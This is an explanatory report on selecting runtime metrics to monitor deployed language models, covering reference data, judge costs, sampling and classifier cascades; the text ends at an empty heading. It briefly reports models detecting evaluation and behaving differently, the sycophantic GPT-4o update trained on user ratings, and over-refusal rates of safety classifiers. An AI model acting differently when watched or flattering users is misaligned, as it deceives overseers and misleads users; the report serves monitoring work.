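# Choosing trustworthiness metrics for monitoring language models in production

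## Monitoring a language model after release

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of one) that could come next in a given text. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and calculating again. A deployed model does this for users in a chat window, a search engine or a company's help page. Monitoring means measuring whether the model's output stays acceptable after deployment.

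Operators of web services already monitor response times, error rates and outages. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They explain that these measures are not enough for a learned model, because the system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. For example, the server logs a confident but wrong answer about a refund the same way it logs a correct one.

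A customer-support assistant might use a search component to retrieve passages from the company's manuals, price lists and returns policy, and a model to write answers from them. If it gives 1,000,000 answers a day and 1% contain an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the retrieved passages do not back up, that makes 10,000 bad answers a day. The operator would not know which answers were bad, and would have to estimate the 1% rate. Groundedness, which many tools call faithfulness, is the degree to which the documents given to the model support its answer. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that can't be measured directly. An answer can be perfectly grounded and still be wrong if, for example, the price list is out of date.

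*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, that someone makes after a system has gone into at least partial working operation. A one-off field study would qualify. A runtime metric is narrower. It is a defined procedure that turns a model's inputs, outputs or internal states into a number or label, and it runs on live traffic, or on a schedule against the live system, while people are using it.

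### What the operator can record

For each exchange, the support company can store the prompt (the customer's question, the earlier turns and the company's standing instructions), the retrieved passages and the answer. An engineer needs the passages to tell whether a poor answer came from a search that missed the right page or from a model that didn't use it.

Some assistants also call tools, triggering other software to look up an order or issue a refund. The log can then record each call, its arguments and the result. Naveed and colleagues warn that checking only the final answer can miss a loop, an unnecessary call, or an unsafe action that led to a correct result.

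Only some suppliers that rent out models over the internet provide token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote. Suppliers rarely provide the model's activations, the intermediate values inside the network, but a company that runs the model on its own machines can save them.

Teams can also monitor user reactions, such as a thumbs-down, a rephrased question, or a demand to speak to a person. These take almost no effort to collect, but they are skewed. One practitioner quoted by Rao and colleagues expected only unhappy customers to answer automated surveys. Users may also approve of wrong answers. A customer who has just received a plausible but false claim about a warranty may well click thumbs-up.

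### Tests, filters and monitors

Before release, developers test a model on a fixed set of questions, usually with known correct answers. The test is repeatable, and a failure harms nobody. But customers do not ask the questions in the test set, the company rewrites its returns policy, and the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. Such changes over time in the inputs, the model or the scorer are called drift. Rao and colleagues add two further limits of testing in advance: the same input can produce different outputs at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. An operator can keep running the old test every night against the live assistant. This also counts as a runtime metric, but it measures performance only on prepared questions, not on the customers' own.

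A filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, lets each answer through or blocks it. A monitor produces a record that people can use to learn how the system is doing. One scorer can feed both, but the number of blocked answers does not measure the failure rate, because it includes acceptable answers that the filter wrongly blocked and omits every failure that it let through. Any monitor placed after the filter receives only the answers that got through.

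A metric can score an answer before or after the user receives it. An inline metric scores the answer before delivery, so the operator can still withhold it, rewrite it or transfer the user to a person. An asynchronous metric scores logged traffic after delivery, so it can be slower and can work on a sample. It cannot protect a user who has already read a false claim, but it can help the operator protect later users.

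### What a score describes and how it errs

A score can describe a token, an answer, a conversation or a time window. In the support example, the low probability of the "30" in "30 days" describes a token. Groundedness usually describes an answer. If an assistant's fifth answer contradicts its second, the failure is in the conversation, and each answer may look fine by itself. Fairness can only be measured across many exchanges, because it requires comparing groups of users.

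The choice of unit, such as an answer or a conversation, changes the reported rate. If 1% of answers contain an unsupported claim, and a conversation has five answers that fail independently, then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of conversations contain at least one. Two dashboards could therefore correctly show 1% and 4.9% for the same assistant. Combining scores from smaller units into a score for a larger one also requires a rule, such as taking the average or the lowest value over tokens, and that rule is part of the metric.

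Most scorers give each answer a number, and the operator picks a threshold above which an answer counts as flagged. Two rates then describe the errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the scorer flags. Many papers call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the scorer flags wrongly.

Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. To compare scorers without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable answer, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

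The AUROC is convenient for papers but can mislead an operator, because it gives weight to thresholds that produce too many false positives to be usable. The support assistant produces 990,000 acceptable answers a day, so a false positive rate of 10% means 99,000 wrong flags. A rate of 1% still means 9,900, about as many as there are real failures. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, would then be only about one half even if the scorer caught every failure. Two scorers with equal AUROCs can also differ widely in sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%.

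### What the catalogues offer

Operators can find many metrics in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public list kept by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The catalogue sorts its entries by eleven objectives. Anyone can submit an entry, and automated searches add more. The OECD states that it does not endorse what it lists.

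*Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, a survey by Helmer, Stein and colleagues from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, starts from this catalogue. Between 14 and 17 April 2025, the researchers filtered it for metrics tagged both "content generation" and "operate & monitor", then searched the research literature and the documentation of well-known testing tools. They judged papers by citation counts and their own assessment, and for software they also used stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 59 metrics, they kept 43 that they considered relevant to trustworthiness and usable in monitoring. Seventeen came from the catalogue, seven from the literature, and 19 from a separate search for metrics that use a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output.

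The table lists the eleven objectives and the number of metrics that Helmer and colleagues assigned to each. One metric can serve several objectives, so the column adds up to more than 43.

| OECD objective | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 28 |
| Performance | 20 |
| Safety | 14 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Human agency and control | 9 |
| Fairness | 8 |
| Transparency | 7 |
| Privacy | 4 |
| Data governance and traceability | 0 |
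| Digital security | 0 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0 |

Monitoring the trustworthiness of a model's answers means monitoring seven properties: accuracy (listed under "performance" in the table), robustness, safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability. The number of metrics listed for each property is a poor guide to how well anyone can measure it. Robustness has the most metrics partly because Helmer and colleagues count the detection of invented facts under it. Two of the four privacy metrics are generic. G-Eval, one of the most general metrics in the collection, has a judge score any criterion the user writes, and it is listed under all eight objectives that have metrics.

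The survey of software tools filtered more than 900 catalogue entries down to 95, and its final list has 23 tools, including some from outside the catalogue. No tool offers close to the full set of metrics, and 11 metrics appear in none. Nine tools measure toxicity, more than any other metric. Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the model), information disclosure, answer relevancy and faithfulness each appear in six. All five metrics rely on a judge. Commercial products are mostly missing because their makers publish too little about what they measure. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and Helmer and colleagues expected it to date quickly.

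The larger difficulty is that the 43 entries are of different kinds, and only some can be used on the support assistant immediately. A faithfulness score, for example, splits an answer into claims and gives the share that the retrieved passages support, so it needs only what is already in the log. XTREME-S is a benchmark, a fixed collection of speech tasks. Attack success rate requires someone to deliberately attack the system and count the successes. BLEU and ROUGE measure how far a text overlaps with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote beforehand, and a new customer question has no such text. Plug and Play Language Models is a method for steering what a model writes and hardly a metric. The mixture comes from the source, the OECD, which lists BLEU, ROUGE and exact match next to perplexity, a score that needs only a model and the text itself.

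Helmer and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that some of the metrics suit only one task and that others depend on datasets that may not reflect real use. They also left out several older scorers because G-Eval had outperformed them. That may be a sound way to rank quality, but an operator with a million answers a day to score might prefer a slightly worse scorer at a hundredth of the price. They conclude that there is no general framework for selecting metrics for a given setting, and that it is hard even to find a set that covers all aspects of trustworthiness.

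### What practitioners report and what the law requires

For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, invited outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant remarked. Another complained that each use case has its own logic for computing metrics, which prevents anyone from building shared monitoring tools. Participants also lacked good datasets of correct answers to measure against, and one thought the field ignores the uncertainty in its measurements. One question the report leaves open is which metrics can carry over from testing before release and which have to change. The quotations come from notes, and the participants had an interest in monitoring, so the workshops show that these complaints exist but provide little evidence of how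 common they are.

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It doesn't specify a metric or threshold. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements that providers have to check, but not Article 72 itself. Those requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, so in practice providers have little to check before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template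 for the monitoring plan. An ordinary customer-support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would be monitoring by choice.

### Five criteria for a runtime metric

Neither the catalogues nor the law, then, will tell the support company which metrics to run. Five criteria can:

1. The metric's reference data, meaning whatever it needs besides the live exchange, such as a correct answer, a test set or users' group membership, must be available when the metric runs.
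2. Its cost must be bearable at a million answers a day, or on a sample large enough to be informative.
3. Its latency must suit its use, since an inline score keeps a customer waiting while an asynchronous one only has to arrive in time for someone to act.
4. Its accuracy in production, on the operator's own traffic and at a threshold that the operator can afford, must be good enough for people to rely on the flags.
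5. Its interpretability must be such that the person on duty can tell from the result what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

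## What reference data each metric needs

A metric can't be computed without all its inputs, so the support company can start by asking what data each candidate metric needs besides the live exchange, who holds that data, and when it becomes available.

| What the metric needs | Examples | Who holds it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Toxicity classifier, check for card numbers in the answer | The operator | Immediately |
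| The retrieved documents | Groundedness, relevance of the passages | The operator's search component | Before the model answers |
| Token probabilities or activations | Perplexity, classifiers that read activations | Whoever runs the model | While the model writes |
| A correct answer | Exact match, BLEU, ROUGE, context recall | Nobody, until a person writes it | Hours or weeks later, for a sample |
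| A fixed test set | XTREME-S, attack success rate | The operator or a research group | Any time, for prepared inputs only |
| Group labels | Difference in failure rates between groups of users | The users, sometimes the customer database | Often never |
| A later outcome | Refused returns, repeat complaints | Other departments of the company | Days or months later |

A toxicity classifier or a groundedness check can run on every answer. Metrics that need a correct answer, a test set, group labels or a later outcome can run only on a sample, on prepared questions or after a delay.

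*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a "data need" for each metric in its catalogue. It lists 21 metrics for a model's text output, five of which measure speed, cost, memory or energy. The support company's log already meets the data need for only two of the other 16: toxicity, which needs only a classifier, and faithfulness, which needs a source document. Exact match needs reference labels, BLEU needs a reference text, ROUGE needs a reference summary, and the fairness gap needs data with group labels.

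The column names the data but not who holds them or when they arrive, and some entries mean something different in production. For example, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is listed with "held-out text", which is text the model did not see in training. Perplexity on held-out text describes the model. An operator can also compute perplexity on the answer the model has just written, which needs only the token probabilities and measures the model's confidence in that answer.

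Refusal rate needs a set of prompts already labeled safe or unsafe. The support company could count refusals in live traffic without such a set, but a 4% refusal rate could mean that the assistant rightly turns down abusive requests or that it turns away ordinary customers. Raza and colleagues' default targets are for a model to refuse 85% to 95% of unsafe prompts and at most 5% of safe ones. The company cannot compare its 4% with either target until it knows which prompts were safe.

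### BLEU and ROUGE on one support answer

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return headphones, and the assistant replies, "You can return headphones within 60 days of delivery." The company shortened the period to 30 days last month. For comparison, an employee writes the correct answer: "You can return headphones within 30 days of delivery."

BLEU counts how many of the answer's word sequences also occur in the reference. Here 8 of the 9 single words match, as do 6 of the 8 pairs, 4 of the 7 triples and 2 of the 6 sequences of four. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. Both sentences have nine words, so there is no penalty:

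BLEU = (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.60

ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE family of scores, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example, that series contains all eight words other than the number. It covers 8/9 of the answer and 8/9 of the reference, and ROUGE-L combines the two shares into a score of 0.89.

The answer gets these fairly high scores although it is wrong in the one word that matters to the customer. A correct reply, "Headphones can go back up to 30 days after they arrive", scores much lower. It shares one two-word sequence with the reference and no three-word sequence, so its basic BLEU score is 0, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.30. METEOR and BERTScore, which are also in the framework, are more tolerant of differences in wording but still need the reference. METEOR accepts synonyms and different forms of a word,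 and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in their context.

Nobody has written reference answers for the questions in live traffic. If the company already had a correct answer to every question, it could send those answers and would not need the model.

### Groundedness on the same answer

A judge or a smaller classifier computes a groundedness score by checking the answer's claims against the retrieved passages, so the score does not need the employee's sentence. This answer makes one claim, that the return period is 60 days. If the search component retrieved the new returns page, which gives 30 days, the claim has no support. The score is 0 out of 1, and the company can flag the answer before the customer sees it.

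Now suppose the search component retrieved last year's returns page, which nobody had deleted. That page gives 60 days, so it fully supports the claim, and the wrong answer gets a perfect score. Vendors' terminology can hide this weakness. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring tool, describes faithfulness as consistency with "the provided ground truth context data", but in the support assistant that data is whatever the search returned.

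Groundedness can also miss omissions. If the new page allows 30 days but excludes opened earphones, an answer that mentions only the 30 days is fully grounded but misleads a customer who has opened theirs. To catch errors in the documents themselves, the company has to check them directly, for instance by looking for pages past their review date or pages that give different return periods.

### Catalogue entries that cannot run as listed

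Some metrics in the OECD's catalogue can't be used until an operator has reference answers, in part because of where the metrics come from. The OECD finds new metrics partly through Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software. Researchers usually test models on datasets that come with answers, so many of the metrics in their papers assume that answers exist.

Exact match is the simplest of these. The OECD entry defines it as the average score over a set of answers, where each answer scores 1 if it is identical to its reference string and 0 otherwise. The 60-day answer scores 0, but so does every correct answer in different words, so the metric does not suit free-text answers about returns. Openlayer's *Exact match*, a page in another vendor's documentation, lists the test as available for monitoring in production, but the user must supply a column of "ground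 truths". Exact match can run live when the output is short and has only one correct form, and another system holds that form. For example, if the assistant copies an order number into a refund form, the order database can supply the reference.

Context recall measures whether the search component found everything that a full answer needs. The OECD entry defines it as:

Context recall = claims in the reference answer that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims in the reference answer

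If the full answer contains both the 30-day period and the exclusion of opened earphones, but the passages include only the period, context recall is 1/2. This would reveal the omission that groundedness missed. The entry recommends context recall particularly for uses like customer support, but operators in customer support have no reference answers for new questions.

Databricks' *Assess performance*, a guide to evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, shows which metrics need reference data in a column headed "Needs ground truth?". A judge can measure the share of retrieved passages that are relevant without ground truth, by comparing each passage with the question. Ground truth is needed to measure the share of the right documents that the search found, because the retrieved passages alone don't show what is missing. The support company could run context recall a day late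 on a sample. Employees would write full answers to some of yesterday's questions, or mark the passages that the search should have found, and a program would compare these with the log.

XTREME-S is less suited to live use. According to the OECD, the benchmark covers 102 languages and four kinds of speech task: recognition, translation, classification and retrieval. It cannot be used to test a text assistant. A company with a telephone assistant could run the recognition tasks on its live system every night to detect a sudden decline, but only on the benchmark's recordings. To score real calls, it would need people to transcribe a sample, and it could then calculate the ordinary word error rate without XTREME-S. Helmer and colleagues found no monitoring tool that offers the benchmark.

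### Substitutes for correct answers

Correct labels for live traffic are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", a phrase Rao and colleagues quote from the research literature. The support company can label a random sample itself, wait for outcomes or rely on its customers' reactions, but each method distorts the results in a different way.

A random sample is the most dependable substitute. The company might draw 500 of the day's million answers at random and have employees compare each with the current policy. The sample's failure rate is correct on average, but if the true rate is 1%, the sample will contain only about five failures, so the daily figure will vary a lot by chance. The graders also make mistakes. If they check answers against the retrieved page instead of the policy in force, they will approve the 60-day answer too. If they grade only answers that customers complained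 about, the sample is no longer random and its failure rate will be far too high. The company can also use good labels to correct the failure rate reported by an automatic scorer.

Some answers can be shown to be right or wrong only later. If the customer sends the headphones back on day 45, the returns department's refusal reveals that the answer was false. By then the company may have replaced the model or corrected the page. Later events also reveal only some mistakes. When the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period is over, the customer keeps the headphones and the mistake is never recorded. Repeat contacts are even harder to interpret, since a customer may write again only because a parcel is late.

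An operator who cannot wait for outcomes may watch for changes in the distribution of the model's outputs. Naveed and colleagues point out that operators can observe this drift without labels, but that it does not establish that performance has fallen. For example, a new product would change what customers ask and what the assistant answers, without necessarily making the answers worse.

Many companies depend on user ratings and complaints. Helmer and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which most of the small and medium-sized German firms relied on people, including users, to notice and report AI errors. They think this may work for some classification systems, but that errors in generated text are much harder to spot.

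People who give ratings also tend to be very satisfied or very dissatisfied. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites an estimate that a plain average of ratings can differ from the system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose that 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied customers click thumbs-down. The company receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 47% approval even though 90% of customers were satisfied.

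The company would need to know how readily each kind of customer clicks to correct the figure. It observes only two numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, which aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of satisfied customers and the click rate of each group. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add assumptions about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, which they say an operator can read from the feedback channel itself. With only weak assumptions, their statistical model's estimates missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. They simulated the feedback, so their results don't show that the correction works on real users.

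*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests whether the sentiment of a software developer's next prompt can substitute for scarce ratings. Only 32 turns had both a sentiment score and a direct rating, and the two agreed more often than chance would explain (χ² = 7.98, p < 0.01). The method can't score an answer if the user leaves without replying, and in customer support a user might do that after a very good answer or a very bad one. Sentiment and ratings both measure satisfaction, so their agreement isn't evidence that either tracks correctness.

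### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

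Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the others kept the old one. In such tests the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it went with the users' reactions.

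The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training the update, which made the model more likely to produce answers that users would rate highly. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If so, OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same quantity it had trained the model to raise. Some participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues worried about this problem, which they called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being informative once people optimise for it.

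OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no approval figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much better the ratings looked. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Feedback on the support assistant has the same limitation, because customers often click before they could discover an error.

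Ratings still had some use in this case. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the rollout, and it notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The support company should read its complaints to find particular answers that may be bad, but it should not treat a high approval rate as evidence of accuracy. To test for sycophancy directly, it could run a nightly test set in which customers insist on a false return period, and count how often the assistant gives in.

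### Limits on access and on keeping logs

Sometimes the data exist but the operator cannot get them. Raza and colleagues explain that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's scores for every possible next token. Some suppliers of hosted models return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. An operator can use these to rank multiple-choice options or, if correct answers are available, to check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. They are not enough to calculate perplexity on text the model did not generate, because the next token in that text may not be among those returned.

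When probabilities are unavailable, Raza and colleagues score the generated text instead and keep those results separate from probability-based ones. The support company's choice of supplier therefore determines which metrics it can run, and if it changes supplier, a metric's new scores may not be comparable with its old ones. Operators that want to monitor activations should plan to run the model themselves.

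Logs raise a privacy problem because support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify a user. They also report that the law may forbid a company to share personal data in its logs without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may prevent sharing too. The support company may therefore not be allowed to send its conversations to another firm's judge.

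The substitutes for correct answers also require private data. For human grading, employees have to read private conversations. For delayed outcomes, the company has to keep each conversation linked to the customer's account until the return or complaint arrives. To compare groups, it needs facts such as age or first language, which most customers never mention to a support assistant. Rao and colleagues list the lack of non-identifying information about users as a gap in current monitoring.

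The company could score each answer immediately, keep the score and delete the text. This works for metrics that need only the exchange, the retrieved passages or the token probabilities. But nobody could read the conversation behind a suspicious score, or rescore last month's traffic with a better judge. A workable compromise is to delete most conversations after a few days and keep a small random sample for longer, with names removed and access limited to the people who grade it.

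## Cost and latency

Once the support company knows which metrics it has the data for, it can work out what each one costs. A check for card numbers costs almost nothing, because it is a short program on the company's own servers. A judge costs money on every call, since suppliers of hosted models charge for each token the model reads or writes. For a metric that uses a judge:

Daily cost = answers × share scored × calls per answer × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

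- *Answers* is the number of answers the assistant gives in a day, here 1,000,000.
- *Share scored* is the fraction of answers that the metric runs on: 1 for all traffic, 0.01 for a 1% sample.
- *Calls per answer* is how often the judge runs on each scored answer. A single overall verdict takes one call. If a faithfulness metric uses one call to list the claims and another to check each claim, an answer with four claims takes five.
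- *Input tokens* are everything the judge reads in one call: its instructions, the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the answer.
- *Output tokens* are everything it writes. Google's price list counts "thinking" tokens, the reasoning that some models write before they answer, as output too.
- *Input price* and *output price* are the supplier's charges per token. Suppliers quote them per million tokens, and output usually costs five to eight times as much as input.

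The cost of human grading is the number of answers multiplied by the cost per answer. If an employee costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes to grade an answer, each answer costs $1, so grading 500 answers a day costs $500 a day.

### A worked example

In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured tokens and costs for a task close to groundedness. At the software company Atlassian, a language model comments on programmers' code changes, and some of its comments describe problems that the code does not contain. The judge receives the code change and the comment, and rates the mismatch between them from 0 to 4. The researchers tested four prompts on two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With the simplest prompt, which asks directly for a rating and a short explanation, a judgement used an average of 2,784 to 3,315 input tokens and 81 to 89 output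 tokens. It cost $0.004 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Gemini.

GPT-5.1 then cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With the lower token counts, judging every answer of the support assistant would cost:

1,000,000 × 1 × 1 × (2,784 × $0.00000125 + 81 × $0.00001) ≈ $4,290 a day

The higher token counts at Gemini's prices of $2 and $12 give about $7,700 a day, less than the $9,000 that the reported average implies. The company would pay roughly $4,000 to $9,000 a day to judge all traffic, or $1.5 million to $3.3 million a year. A 1% sample would cost $40 to $90 a day. These figures are for code comments, so the company should replace the token counts with its own.

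Input accounts for more than four fifths of the judge's cost. Sending the judge fewer passages would therefore save more than asking it for a shorter explanation, but it will flag supported claims if it doesn't receive the passages that support them.

Having the judge reason more cost more but improved accuracy only slightly. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared judges on 143 human-labelled comments using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. Their most elaborate prompt made the judge argue for and against each comment before deciding. It raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.85 with Gemini, for an extra $0.005 per judgement, and from 0.75 to 0.76 with GPT-5.1, for an extra $0.007. On the support assistant's full traffic, that would add $5,000 to $7,000 a day. Only 32 of the 143 comments were ungrounded, so changed verdicts on a few of them could account for the whole gain.

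The researchers also compared the verdicts with programmers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on 557 comments. Between 67% and 72% of the comments that the judges passed had a thumbs-up, compared with 66% of all the rated comments. The judges' approval was therefore a weak predictor of whether programmers liked a comment, although the researchers describe the result as good alignment.

### How prices have moved

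The table applies the formula to one judgement per answer, with 3,000 input tokens and 85 output tokens. The GPT-5.1 prices come from *HalluJudge*, and the others come from OpenAI's and Google's price lists in autumn 2026.

| Judge model | Price per million tokens, input / output | All traffic, per day | 1% sample, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 / $10 | $4,600 | $46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $340 | $3.40 |
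| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $6,850 | $69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $34,250 | $343 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $1,110 | $11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $2,570 | $26 |
| Gemini Pro, third generation | $2 / $12 | $7,020 | $70 |

Prices have fallen fastest for the cheapest models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its smallest current model, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. For the support company, that would have lowered the bill for judging all traffic from about $3,500 a day to $700, and the next version of Luna would have halved the remaining bill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year.

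That estimate applies to the cheapest model that reaches a given level, and the price of a particular model can stay the same or rise. Google still charges $2 and $12 for its third-generation Pro model, and it will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. An operator therefore saves mainly by switching judges, but a new judge may score the same answers differently or be worse at the task. Even the two large models in *HalluJudge* differed by 0.07 in F1 with the same simple prompt. Before switching to Luna, the company should run both judges on a few hundred answers that employees have already labelled.

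Google also halves its prices for batch jobs, which it processes when it has spare capacity. The delay rules out inline checks but is often acceptable for asynchronous ones.

### What sampling gives up

Sampling reduces the bill in proportion to the share of answers checked and still gives a usable estimate of the failure rate. A random 1% of the assistant's traffic is 10,000 answers a day. If 1% of all answers contain an unsupported claim, the sample will include about 100 such answers, give or take 20 by chance. That is enough to track the overall rate, but detecting a small change requires a larger sample.

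If a judge scores a random 1% of answers, it will skip about 9,900 of every 10,000 bad ones, and the company cannot withhold those answers or write to the customers who received them. Running the sampled checks inline would protect only about one affected customer in a hundred. Random samples can also miss rare failures, since a fault that affects ten answers a day will appear in a 1% sample about once every ten days.

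The company can spend the same money less evenly. Suppose answers about refunds make up 5% of traffic, and 4% of them contain an unsupported claim, against 0.84% of all other answers. Scoring 10% of refund answers and 0.5% of the rest takes 9,750 judgements, slightly fewer than an even 1% sample. It finds about 240 bad answers instead of 100. The dashboard then has to weight each group by its share of traffic:

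0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.84% ≈ 1.0%

Without the weights it would show about 2.5%, because the sample contains far more refund answers than the traffic does.

Another way is to check every answer with expensive consequences. If the assistant issues a refund in 1% of its answers, running an inline judge on those answers also costs $40 to $90 a day at the *HalluJudge* prices. The judge can stop a wrong refund before it is paid, but this method doesn't estimate how often the other 99% of answers are wrong.

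### The arithmetic of a cascade

A company that wants every answer scored can use a cascade, in which a cheap scorer sees all traffic and passes only uncertain or suspicious cases to an expensive one. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap first stage per answer, c₂ the cost of the expensive second stage, and p the share of answers passed on. Every answer incurs c₁, and a share p also incurs c₂:

Cost per answer = c₁ + p × c₂

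Dividing by c₂ gives the cost relative to running the second stage on everything:

Relative cost = c₁/c₂ + p

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the relative cost is 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the operator should look for a cheaper first stage before trying to pass on fewer answers. Halving the first stage's price would reduce the relative cost to 0.27, while halving the share passed on would reduce it only to 0.38.

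For example, the support company could have GPT-6 Luna judge every answer for $340 a day and send 10% of them to GPT-6.1 Sol for another $685. The total of about $1,025 is 15% of the cost of using Sol on every answer.

The saving comes with lower sensitivity, because the second stage never receives the bad answers that the first stage misses. If the first stage sends on 90% of bad answers and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. The operator can lower the first stage's threshold to catch more, but this increases p, the share of answers sent to the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage adds one extra judgement and does not by itself block an answer, so the threshold can be much lower than in a filter.

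### Anthropic's figures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports actual costs for such a cascade at Anthropic. The cascade screens conversations with the company's model, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The researchers put the first stage's share of the total cost at approximately 77%, which matches the formula.

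The overall savings match the formula less closely. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than an older single classifier, and the new second stage alone cost 3 times less than that classifier. The cascade therefore cost 0.56 times as much as its second stage alone, while the formula gives 0.43. Rounding could explain most of the gap, since a true saving of 2.5 times from the second stage would give 0.46. Operators should still measure a cascade's cost in operation before budgeting for it.

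In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that adds almost no cost because it reads activations Claude has already computed. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. The formula then gives a relative cost of 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which is consistent with the roughly 8-fold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's earlier system, from 2025, increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new system adds roughly 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of queries. At the support assistant's volume, the earlier system would add 3,800 refusals a day, and the new one would refuse 500 queries a day.

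Anthropic estimated the new system's 1% figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but measured the 0.05% figure on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. During that month the classifiers ran in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The same classifier also adds a smaller percentage of extra compute to a model that uses more compute.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one. But Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, with a different threshold, and it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third. The evidence for cheaper screening is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large fall in wrongly refused queries.

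### What OpenAI and Google report

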